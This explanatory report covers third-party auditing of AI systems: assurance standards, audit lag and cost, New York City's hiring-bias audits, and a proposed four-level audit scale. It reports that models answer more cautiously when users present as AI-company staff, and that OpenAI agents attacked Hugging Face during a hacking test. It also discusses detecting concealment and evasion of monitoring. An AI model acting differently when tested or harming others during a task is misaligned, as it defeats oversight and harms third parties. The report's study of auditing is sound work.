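# Third-party auditing of AI systems: standards, speed and cost

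## What an external AI audit requires

An external audit of an AI system is a systematic examination by a qualified third party, meaning neither the developer nor a customer. The auditor gathers evidence and states whether the developer's claims are accurate or whether the system meets certain criteria. Investors have long relied on such audits of company accounts, and regulators use similar ones for aircraft, medical devices and computer security. The practice is still new in AI. Six US technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

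Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that much of the information about an advanced AI system's safety is confidential, often for good reason, and takes an expert to interpret. Publishing more of it would therefore not be enough to let buyers, insurers or governments judge the system. The developer's own safety staff can see the confidential material, but they work under pressure to sign off in time for a launch. An external auditor also sees it and publishes a conclusion that other people can use. Accountants call the confidence this gives readers "assurance".

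### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a software company sells gas suppliers a chatbot that answers their customers' messages. The company claims that the chatbot immediately passes any report of a suspected gas leak to a human emergency operator. Insurers want someone outside the company to confirm this before they cover the suppliers.

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), is an international standard for accountants examining things other than past financial accounts. It requires every engagement to have at least three parties. One is responsible for the thing examined (here the software company), a practitioner examines it, and the intended users act on the result (here the suppliers and insurers).

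The auditor and the company first agree on the scope, which is what the audit will cover. They choose version 4 of the chatbot, in English, as customers used it in March, and exclude voice calls, data security and the company's other products. A narrow scope is legitimate, but readers easily forget it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake limited findings for an endorsement of the whole system. (Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells such assessments, and so has an interest in stricter rules.) Brundage and colleagues describe a related error, in which an auditor correctly clears a company's most visible system while nobody examines a riskier one at the same company. Unless the law compels the work, the IAASB requires an auditor to refuse an assurance engagement if the client restricts the scope so far that no conclusion will be possible.

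The next step is to set the audit criteria, which are the requirements, tests and thresholds against which the auditor will judge the evidence. The IAASB rules out vague descriptions of expectations, so "The chatbot handles leaks safely" would not qualify. It asks for criteria that are relevant to the users' decisions, complete, neutral, understandable, and reliable enough that different auditors applying them would get reasonably consistent results. The users must also be able to see the criteria. The parties agree that the chatbot may fail to pass on at most one in 1,000 messages that report a suspected leak.

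What an auditor can examine depends on the level of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send messages and read the replies. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the scores a chatbot uses to separate urgent messages from ordinary ones. White-box access extends to the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, and to full records. Access to documents and staff also matters. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, says that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as an auditor with none, and that auditors need access to people above all.

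Then the auditor collects evidence. If the auditor sends 100 leak reports and the chatbot passes on every one, that is weak evidence that it meets a limit of one miss in 1,000. A chatbot that misses one leak in 100, ten times the limit, would still pass on all 100 reports 37 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). To be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is below one in 1,000, the auditor needs about 3,000 representative leak reports without a miss. The auditor also reads real logs from March, repeats some of the company's own tests, interviews the engineers and confirms that the tested version is the one customers use.

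Krywko reports that in August 2026 the research lab Transluce found that leading language models behave differently depending on the identity the user presents, and answer more cautiously when users present themselves as employees of AI companies. The effects were small on average, but they give an auditor reason to doubt that a test resembles ordinary use. Chiodo proposes sampling the model when it has no sign that anyone is testing it. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling real conversations does not help anyone anticipate new problems.

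The auditor draws a conclusion from the evidence at one of two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and states the result positively: "In our opinion, the chatbot met the one-in-1,000 limit in March, in all material respects." For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk and reports only finding no sign of a problem: "On the basis of our tests, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the chatbot exceeded the limit in March." Neither is a guarantee. *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, published by ICAEW, the accountants' institute of England and Wales, explains that the risk never falls to zero. The IAASB expects a more detailed account of the work behind a limited conclusion, because "nothing has come to our attention" means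 little to readers who do not know where the auditor looked. An auditor who finds a serious but contained problem adds an exception to the conclusion, and one who cannot get enough evidence may have to decline to give a conclusion.

The written report sets out the audit's scope, criteria and level of assurance, along with the auditor's reasoning and reservations. Brundage and colleagues propose letting the company correct factual errors in a draft and put its objections on record. The full report would go to the company's board and a summary to the public. The report also needs either an expiry date or a list of the conditions under which it is valid, such as version 4 of the system with the current filter settings.

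### Evaluation, verification, red-teaming and internal review

People often use "audit" interchangeably with the names of related activities. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* groups the activities done by outside parties as "third-party AI assessment". The differences between these activities affect what a reader can conclude from each one.

An evaluation measures what a system can do or tends to do. Sending the chatbot 3,000 messages and counting the misses is an evaluation, but it doesn't include a judgment of whether that number of misses is acceptable. Verification confirms one specific claim, for example that the company switched on a new leak filter on 3 March. Red-teamers attack the system in any way they can think of, perhaps by describing the leak in slang. They are good at finding failures that no checklist covers, but when they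 find none, they may just not have thought of the right attack. Internal reviewers often have the best access, but they answer to the company, and Brundage and colleagues do not consider even a separate internal audit department independent enough.

An auditor can draw on all of this work but must then weigh it against the criteria and take responsibility for the result. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI agents, reserves that last step for a named human with the authority to withhold the audit opinion, even when AI systems produced the evidence. It also grades each audit by its weakest element, so excellent evidence cannot make up for an auditor's lack of independence.

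### Four meanings of "agreed standards"

People who complain that AI auditing lacks agreed standards may mean that there is no agreement on what to measure and how, what result is acceptable, how to conduct the audit, or who may conduct it. The first two make up the audit criteria. Rules for conducting the audit are called auditing standards. Rules about who may audit lead to accreditation, in which an authority formally recognizes that a body is competent and independent enough.

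Without an agreed way to measure how often a chatbot misses a report of a gas leak, two honest auditors can get different results for the same chatbot. One sends plain sentences such as "I can smell gas" and finds no misses. The other writes as worried customers do, with spelling mistakes and with the leak in the third line of a complaint about a bill, and finds 12 misses in 1,000. A supplier using such reports to compare two chatbots would mostly be comparing the auditors' methods.

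An audit requires an agreed limit on acceptable errors. Suppose an auditor tests software that screens messages for reports of gas leaks, using a set of difficult messages that everyone has accepted, and finds two misses in 1,000. The software company calls this excellent because tired human operators miss more, while the insurer calls it a failure because a missed leak could cause an explosion. The auditor has no authority to decide how many missed leaks are tolerable, so without an agreed limit the work is only an evaluation. The company could set its own limit, but it would then have a reason to choose a lenient one. AI law has a similar gap. Brundage and colleagues observe that existing rules generally require developers to have some safety policy but make few demands on its substance. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) replaces the single pass mark with a matrix that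 defines several levels of maturity for each property tested, though someone still has to decide which level is good enough.

Even when the method and limit are both fixed, one auditor could let the company pick 100 old messages from its logs, run them once and report compliance, while another could draw 3,000 at random and interview the engineers. Without an auditing standard, the two reports may look alike. *ISAE 3000* provides such a standard for accountants. It covers planning, evidence and reporting for almost any subject, but not how a chatbot should behave. The profession can therefore have mature auditing standards while AI still lacks criteria to audit against.

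An audit also requires auditors who are independent and qualified. Otherwise, the firm that designed the leak filter might win the contract to audit it, or the job might go to accountants with nobody on the team who can test a language model. Desai criticizes the September 2026 White House accord on AI for calling for independent assessments without defining who qualifies or what independence requires. Proposals to station auditors inside AI companies also raise concerns about independence. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that this arrangement was a recipe for "cultural capture".

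In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed audit criteria for the most advanced systems. *Required Evaluations* (2024), by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, listed the lack of standards among the arguments against compulsory audits. This is a stronger argument against comparing audits, or attaching legal consequences to them, than against carrying them out. The IAASB allows criteria written for a single engagement, provided they do not mislead and the report alerts readers to any special purpose. It also allows an auditor to examine only the part of a subject for which suitable criteria exist. Setting criteria early has drawbacks too, because developers learn to optimise for the test and standards bodies take years to revise criteria that AI development makes outdated in months.

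### Audit lag and validity

An audit is timely if readers get its conclusion while it still holds. Audit lag, *L*, is the time from the date the audited evidence describes to the publication of the auditor's conclusion. Validity, *V*, is the time from that date to the next material change, which is a change to the system or company large enough that the conclusion may no longer hold. Readers can rely on the published conclusion for a period of *V* − *L*. If *L* exceeds *V*, they cannot rely on it at all.

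Suppose the evidence describes the chatbot as it was on 31 March and the report appears on 30 June, 91 days later. If the company replaces the underlying model once a year, insurers have about nine months to use the conclusion. If it replaces the model every six weeks, the audited version is replaced on 12 May and its successor on 23 June, so even if the auditor made no mistake, the report describes a version that is no longer sold. Cutting the lag to 30 days would give readers 12 days to use the conclusion before the auditor had to start again.

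A small edit to the chatbot's instructions or a looser filter can change how it handles leaks without any new model, and a new version may leave that handling unchanged. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and that the field has no consensus on how large a change should trigger a fresh audit. They would match the frequency of checks to the speed of change, with deep reviews of a company's governance once or twice a year, extra reviews after releases and incidents, and automated monitoring of behaviour that shifts daily. For the chatbot, an auditor might examine once a year how the company tests its releases, and have software rerun the 3,000 messages after every edit. A conclusion about the company's procedures would stay valid longer than one about version 4, but the insurer would learn less from it about whichever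 version is answering customers.

### What an audit costs and who pays

Auditor labour is the most visible cost. In comments to NTIA, the AI company Hugging Face listed technical, legal and social expertise, data preparation and computing as cost drivers. Chiodo argues that every role on the development team needs a counterpart on the audit team. Such people are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people at specialised non-profits and government institutes work full time on evaluating the safety of the most advanced AI.

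Computing adds to the bill when tests are long or numerous. The audited company also pays for its own staff's time, since engineers have to find records, explain them and attend interviews. Secure access costs money too, because the company may need isolated test environments, monitored laptops and confidentiality agreements before it can show auditors its secrets. Finally, a company that holds back a release until the auditor finishes loses sales, and its customers wait for the improvements. The cost of this delay doesn't appear on an invoice, but for a large developer it could exceed all the others.

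In comments to NTIA, the US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre estimated that an audit costs "hundreds of thousands of dollars", and the Certification Working Group replied that audit costs are modest compared with the cost of developing a system. Both can be right, since a sum that a large company could easily afford could keep a small firm out of the market. Commenters' proposals for reducing costs included tools that let auditors query a company's data without obtaining all of it, and a shared board to develop audit standards.

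Philanthropists and the developers themselves currently fund most outside assessment of AI. A developer that chooses and pays its auditor can replace it the next year, so a rule that the fee must not depend on the result removes only part of the pressure on the auditor. Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of funding: insurers, business customers, a fund run by a regulator, or an industry-wide levy. Insurers look promising because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. However, there is little evidence on these alternatives, and Brundage and colleagues recommend none of them.

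### Depth, speed and cost

A deeper audit needs more evidence, and therefore more time or more people. The auditor of the chatbot could shorten the lag by hiring more staff and running tests in parallel, which raises the price, or by sending fewer messages and skipping the interviews, which weakens the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels that reflect this relationship, ranging from a check lasting a few weeks to continuous verification. Automation, shared tests, or auditing a company's procedures instead of each version might reduce the time or staff needed, but any of these could also hide a loss of depth. Other sectors have faced the same pressures for decades, and their records can show what examiners gave up when audits had to be thorough, quick and affordable at once, and whether anyone found a way to achieve all three.

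## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

The chatbot's auditor had to agree with the software company on what to measure, but for hiring software, New York City sets the measure by rule. Local Law 144, which the city council passed in 2021, forbids employers from using certain software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for race and sex bias within the past year. When the law took effect in July 2023, New York became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded. The required calculation is cheap and quick, but few employers have published an audit, and a good result is weak evidence that the software treats applicants fairly.

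### What the law requires

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and wrote its detailed requirements. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law covers software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates, but only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people. An employer that treats the score as one of several equally important factors therefore needs no audit.

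The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor also must not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. DCWP's definition requires independence but sets no test of technical competence. The employer must obtain the audit, but the vendor can hire the auditor if the employer contributes its data, according to the finance magazine CFO.

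The employer must post a summary on the jobs section of its website with the audit date, the data source, and the number of applicants and results for each group. It must also notify candidates at least 10 business days before using the tool. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and *Null Compliance* calculates a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. The law's text doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job posting.

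### The impact ratio

An auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward. The auditor then divides that rate by the highest selection rate of any group to get the group's impact ratio.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software sends 40 of the men and 30 of the women on to an interview. The selection rates are 40 per cent for men and 30 per cent for women. Each group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, which gives 1.00 for men and 0.75 for women. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex, such as Black women. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data.

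Some tools score candidates without selecting anyone. For these tools, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. DCWP illustrates this with an imaginary tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Of 16 Hispanic men, 75 per cent score above the median, compared with 25 per cent of 12 Asian women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.33. In groups this small, one person can change the ratio considerably. If a fourth Asian woman had scored above the median, it would have been 0.44.

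An employer could publish that 0.33 and keep using the tool, because the law sets no pass mark. Federal guidelines on employee selection do contain an informal one, the four-fifths rule. If a group's selection rate is less than 80 per cent of the highest group's rate, federal agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact. The 0.75 in the example is below this threshold, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the enforcer of federal workplace discrimination law, calls "merely a rule of thumb". A low ratio is a reason to investigate further, and a high one doesn't prove that the employer treated applicants fairly.

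Former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows explains in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the next question in a federal case is whether the tool measures what the job requires. She also warns that the Trump administration is attacking the legal protection against practices with unequal effects. That protection still gives employers a reason to fear their own audits, because an employer that publishes a low ratio to comply with city law may be giving evidence to the EEOC or to a rejected applicant's lawyer.

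### How employers responded

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked employers to correct mistakes. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5 per cent) had posted an audit. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the figure may not hold for employers such as warehouses or restaurants.

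The other 95 per cent did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such software, and others may have decided that the law does not cover theirs. An outsider cannot tell which explanation applies, a situation the study calls "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two employers using identical software can reach different conclusions about whether the law applies, depending on how much weight each says it gives the software's score.

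One employer replied that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes other employers doing the same. Dropping the tools protects applicants from any that are biased, but human recruiters whom nobody audits may then screen them instead.

Other employers seem to have paid for audits and kept them private. In interviews cited in *Null Compliance*, several auditors said that clients had done this with tools covered by the law. The auditors also thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below the four-fifths threshold, yet only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below it. Selective publication would explain the difference, though the researchers could not prove it.

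Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found less favourable results in a larger collection of audits. *Auditing the Audits* covers all 116 they could find up to November 2024, in 44 reports. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. The difference from *Null Compliance* is smaller than it looks, because that paper counted individual ratios and a single audit can contain more than 20 of them.

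### Enforcement

DCWP mostly waited for complaints and received very few. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that DCWP had checked the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same material and found at least 17 potential violations.

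The 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting Group, which sells such audits. One company could have several violations, so the 17 do not show that more than half of the 32 companies broke the law. DCWP had taken the 32 from researchers' lists of employers with published audits, so neither its check nor the state's could catch an employer that should have published an audit but had not.

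The low number of complaints was not evidence of compliance either. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75 per cent of the calls never reached DCWP. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising among other things to monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

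Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, reports that DCWP has a new commissioner, more staff and a bigger budget, and lists algorithmic decision-making among its early priorities. The audit rules have stayed the same. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) only orders research into how such tools affect the city's own employees. Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) points out that Connecticut used New York's law as one of its models for a 2026 act, but required notices to applicants and employees instead of bias audits.

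### Price, duration and comparability

Most auditors do not publish their prices. *How much does a NYC bias audit cost?* (Langley, 2026) lists prices of $1,950 for one tool and $3,950 for two or three at Bias Audit USA, a small firm. It gives a range of low-to-mid five figures for complex work by large firms. These figures come from one seller, so they give only a rough idea of the market. Even the large-firm range is well below the US Chamber of Commerce's six-figure estimate for AI audits in general.

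The audits are also fast. The auditing firm BABL AI says in its *NYC Bias Audit* that they take an average of two to three weeks after the client has submitted all the documents. In Bloomberg Government's *New York City's AI Hiring Bias Law Creates Hurdles for Companies* (2023), Victoria Lipnic, a former acting EEOC chair whose firm conducts these audits, similarly estimated a couple of weeks, or longer if the auditor has to keep asking for data. Many employers avoid recording applicants' race and sex, so assembling the data can be harder than analysing it.

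The audits are cheap largely because the metric is fixed. Nobody has to negotiate criteria or examine the model, and once the auditor has a table of applicants by group and outcome, most of the remaining work is division. A common metric also lets people compare tools. It allowed Gerchick and colleagues to combine the work of 11 auditors into one dataset, though this took them hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central register.

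The auditors did not always calculate the impact ratio in the same way. In 54 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate. Auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. This is a problem with auditing standards as well as measurement. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

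Missing data casts more doubt on the results. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Suppose the software in the earlier example had screened 20 people of unknown sex as well as the 100 men and 100 women. If all 20 were women and none advanced, the selection rate for women would be 30/120, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.75 to 0.63. If all 20 women advanced instead, the ratio would rise to 1.04. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for the published audits and found that, in the worst case, 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. The figure fell to 28 per cent when they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones.

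Price probably did little to limit the number of published audits. At $1,950, an audit costs less than two days of maximum fines for a single violation. A lawsuit over a low ratio could cost far more, and an employer that published nothing had little reason to expect a fine. *Auditing Work* (2024), which draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concludes that the law failed to create an effective auditing regime.

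### What the ratio leaves out

DCWP lets auditors pool data from several employers and jobs, which can hide opposite biases in different jobs. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for engineering jobs, and 30 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women for nursing jobs. In each job, the sex selected less often has an impact ratio of 0.50. When the data are pooled, the tool has selected 90 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, so both ratios are 1.00. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for ignoring this difference between overall and job-level ratios.

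The scoring rate has a similar weakness. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is 1.00, even if the ten highest scorers are all men. An employer that interviews only those ten will meet no women. Before the law took effect, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argued in *Local Law 144* that the measure could not reliably detect bias. They worked for Holistic AI, which later produced a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

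The audit also doesn't test whether the software can identify good candidates. A program that chose applicants by coin toss would score close to 1.00 in any large sample. The rules allow auditors to use test data when there is too little real data, and Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which a random number generator produced the applicants' scores, so the results were not evidence of how the tool treats real people.

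The audits can also be out of date. If an auditor uses hiring data from 2024 and reports in January 2025, the employer may rely on the result until January 2026, even if the vendor has since changed the model several times. Langley tells customers that a significant change calls for a new audit, but the audit section of DCWP's rule sets only a one-year limit. Some of the 2024 audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined appeared to use data from the same period as the previous year's audits.

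The required audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity. It omits disability and age, although federal law protects workers on both grounds. An auditor following New York's rules would not have looked for the bias in the EEOC's first algorithmic hiring case, settled in 2023, which concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants.

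## A proposed scale of four audit levels, with durations and prices

New York's law requires every auditor to perform the same cheap calculation. By contrast, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al.), the most detailed proposal for auditing the developers of the most advanced AI, leaves most of the criteria open and uses four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to define how thorough an audit should be.

The proposal covers "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that promotes such audits. AVERI runs pilots but doesn't intend to become a large audit firm. Brundage told Fortune (2026) that existing accounting and testing firms, or new start-ups, could do the regular work. Several of the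 paper's 48 authors work for organisations that already test AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and these organisations would gain from a bigger market for audits.

### The four levels

At AAL-1 and AAL-2, an auditor can catch errors and carelessness but will probably miss deliberate deception. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are for readers who think the company might cheat. Brundage and colleagues describe the levels as follows, with their judgment of each level's readiness in January 2026.

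| | AAL-1: limited assurance | AAL-2: moderate assurance | AAL-3: high assurance | AAL-4: very high assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | A few weeks to a few months | Several months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| **Access** | Black-box access to several versions, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Grey-box access; safety documents; samples of logs and training data; staff interviews | White-box access to all models; training data; any process, decision or relevant employee | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs of all infrastructure and short-notice site inspections |
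| **Methods** | Private tests for dangerous capabilities; some red-teaming | Repeating some of the company's own tests; extensive red-teaming; checking that the tested model is the one in use | Automated monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen; accounting for computing use | Several independent teams; cryptographic and physical checks of chips; rewards for whistleblowers |
| **Can detect** | Dangers that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; gaps between policy and practice | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
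| **Cannot detect** | Abilities that only skilled testers can bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Sabotage of the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised chip supplies | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in cryptography |
| **Readiness** | Feasible already | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027, if major investment begins soon | Possibly late 2027, on the same condition |
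| **Price** | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a developer claims that its new model cannot reliably help anyone invent a cyberattack. The developer ran ten internal tests and reported only the three with reassuring results. An AAL-1 auditor gives the model hacking tasks for three weeks, finds nothing alarming and accepts most of the developer's written account without checking it. An AAL-2 auditor also reads samples of the test logs and repeats some of the tests, so they have a good chance of discovering the seven unreported tests.

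If the company has secretly trained a second, more capable model, the AAL-2 auditor will probably miss it. At AAL-3, the auditor compares the total work done by the company's chips with the amount its declared projects needed, and a large gap suggests a hidden training run. An AAL-4 auditor also examines the chips, in case the company falsified its records.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports among the first AAL-1 audits, but concede that some other professions would not call such limited work an audit. They think AAL-4 might eventually be used to verify a US-China agreement on AI safety.

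### When one system stands for the whole company

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a conclusion that is right about the part examined but misleading about the company. For example, auditors might clear a company's best-known chatbot but miss a riskier system, such as an unreleased research model, a version adapted for one customer, or an internal tool with wider permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues do not think such errors are rare.

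An auditor can make this mistake even with a single product, by testing the model in one configuration while customers use it in another, perhaps with web search switched on or a filter relaxed. Components that are safe on their own can also be unsafe in combination. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help with it when other software links many separate steps. Conversely, strong controls around a model can keep the risk low even if the model has dangerous abilities.

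Similarly, a company might secure its public service well but its model weights badly. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the safeguards that the auditor had tested. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have already taken AI research from at least two frontier developers.

The proposed solution is to examine a company's AI systems, computing hardware and governance together. Computing records can reveal a model that nobody mentioned, and interviews can reveal that staff ignore the written release procedure. Most of this work begins at AAL-2. An AAL-1 report provides little information about a company as a whole, unless the company does almost nothing besides developing the audited system.

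### Conclusions that lapse

Brundage and colleagues want yearly or half-yearly reviews, extra checks after major events, and automated monitoring that would alert the auditor if the deployed system's behaviour left the approved range. They also want audit conclusions to lapse when the conditions they depend on no longer hold.

Suppose an auditor clears a model on 1 March on the condition that it cannot browse the web, and the company turns on web browsing nine days later. The conclusion about the model lapses, or drops to a lower status until the auditor reviews the model again, even though nobody has found a fault. The auditor's findings about how the board approves releases still stand. If the certificate were instead valid for a fixed year, like New York's, customers could keep relying on the whole report until the following March.

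Someone has to set the threshold for a change that matters, low enough to catch small edits with large effects but high enough that auditors don't spend their time on trivial updates. Someone also has to notice the change. Companies could announce their updates, but an auditor who relies on announcements is trusting the company again. The stampr-AI project looks for changes in a model's "fingerprint" from outside the company. Brundage and colleagues think such methods may detect new weights, but they found little research on whether outsiders can reliably detect new instructions or filters, which a company can change much more easily.

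Continuous monitoring starts only at AAL-2, so the cheapest audits go out of date fastest. A company that made four major releases a year and bought an AAL-1 audit of each for $450,000, the middle of the estimated range, would spend $1.8 million, well above the starting price of AAL-2. Repeat audits would probably cost less because the auditor would already know the company, but the yearly total could still be high.

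### Where the money might go

Brundage and colleagues call their prices loose estimates "with very high uncertainty" and give no breakdown. One way to check them is against AVERI's own budget. Fortune reports that AVERI wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff and two years of operations. That is about $464,000 per person per year, or $9,000 a week, including overhead. AVERI is a think tank, so an audit firm's costs could differ considerably.

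The table below illustrates an AAL-1 audit by five people over eight weeks. It assumes that a third of the $9,000 is overhead.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 40 staff-weeks at $6,000 | $240,000 |
| Overhead | $3,000 per staff-week for management, insurance, legal work and secure equipment | $120,000 |
| Computing | $32,000 for standard tests and $18,000 for red-teaming | $50,000 |
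| **Total** | | **$410,000** |

With the same computing budget, the full AAL-1 price range would pay for a team of five for roughly 6 to 12 weeks. This fits the duration that Brundage and colleagues give, so their lower estimate is at least internally consistent.

The computing figure comes from recent tests of AI agents. These systems carry out a task in many steps, such as reading files, running commands and correcting their own mistakes, and each step costs money. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median of about $800 for running one agent through eight benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). An auditor who tested four versions of a model, each with and without its safety filters, and repeated everything five times would need 40 such rounds, costing about $32,000.

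Prices vary widely around that median. The cheapest benchmark in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) averaged $13 per evaluation, but the researchers decided not to run Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on a web-browsing benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the leaderboard team spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, or less than $2 each. Running GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, once with a frontier model can cost $2,829.

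The article also describes a 33-fold difference in cost between agent configurations on identical tasks. Much of the difference came from the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. Scaffolds also affect accuracy, so an auditor who uses a cheaper one may conclude that a model cannot do something when it only lacked the right tools. *EarlyEval* (2026) proposes predicting an agent's result before it finishes the task. This may work well for a developer comparing versions, but an auditor looking for rare failures could miss one that appears only at the end.

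Computing costs rise much further when the auditor must find out what agents did as well as whether they succeeded. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, during an OpenAI test of their hacking skills. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that they used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. The researchers had around 1,300 extremely long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents they called "often-unreliable". *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) adds that OpenAI had to raise the team's usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (small units of text) a minute.

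If the audit in the illustration needed as much computing as the incident investigation, its total would rise from $410,000 to $760,000, above the AAL-1 range, though an incident investigation is not a routine AAL-1 audit. Automation may reduce the staff an audit needs without making it cheaper.

*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* explains that testing new capabilities thoroughly and promptly may cost millions of dollars a year, while a capability usually gets much cheaper to run soon after it first appears. Delaying tests would therefore save money, but by the time they are cheap, many more people can afford to use the capability, including for harm.

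The estimate for the two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, looks low. At AVERI's rate, $4 million a year would pay for fewer than nine people, even with no spending on computing. AAL-3 requires several accredited auditors to follow all the major training runs and releases at a large company. AAL-4 adds more teams, site inspections and destructive tests of sample chips, yet Brundage and colleagues give the same price for both.

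### If the audited company pays

The pressure on an auditor to please a client grows with that client's share of the auditor's income. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of an audit firm's fees raises doubts about the firm's independence. A firm that audits only frontier developers could hardly stay below that limit, because there are so few of them, and even with five equal clients it would get 20 per cent of its income from each.

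For AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues insist that the money come from someone other than the audited company. Each of the alternatives they list has weaknesses:

- **Insurers** in some cases already exclude harm caused by AI from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work better for ordinary business risks than for the fundamental uncertainties of frontier development. An insurer has little reason to pay for an audit of a catastrophe it will not cover.
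- **Business customers** would each prefer another customer to pay. Some developers have no customers at all.
- **A fund run by a regulator** would remove the company's control over the auditor's income. The quality of the audits would then depend on how well the regulator chose auditors.
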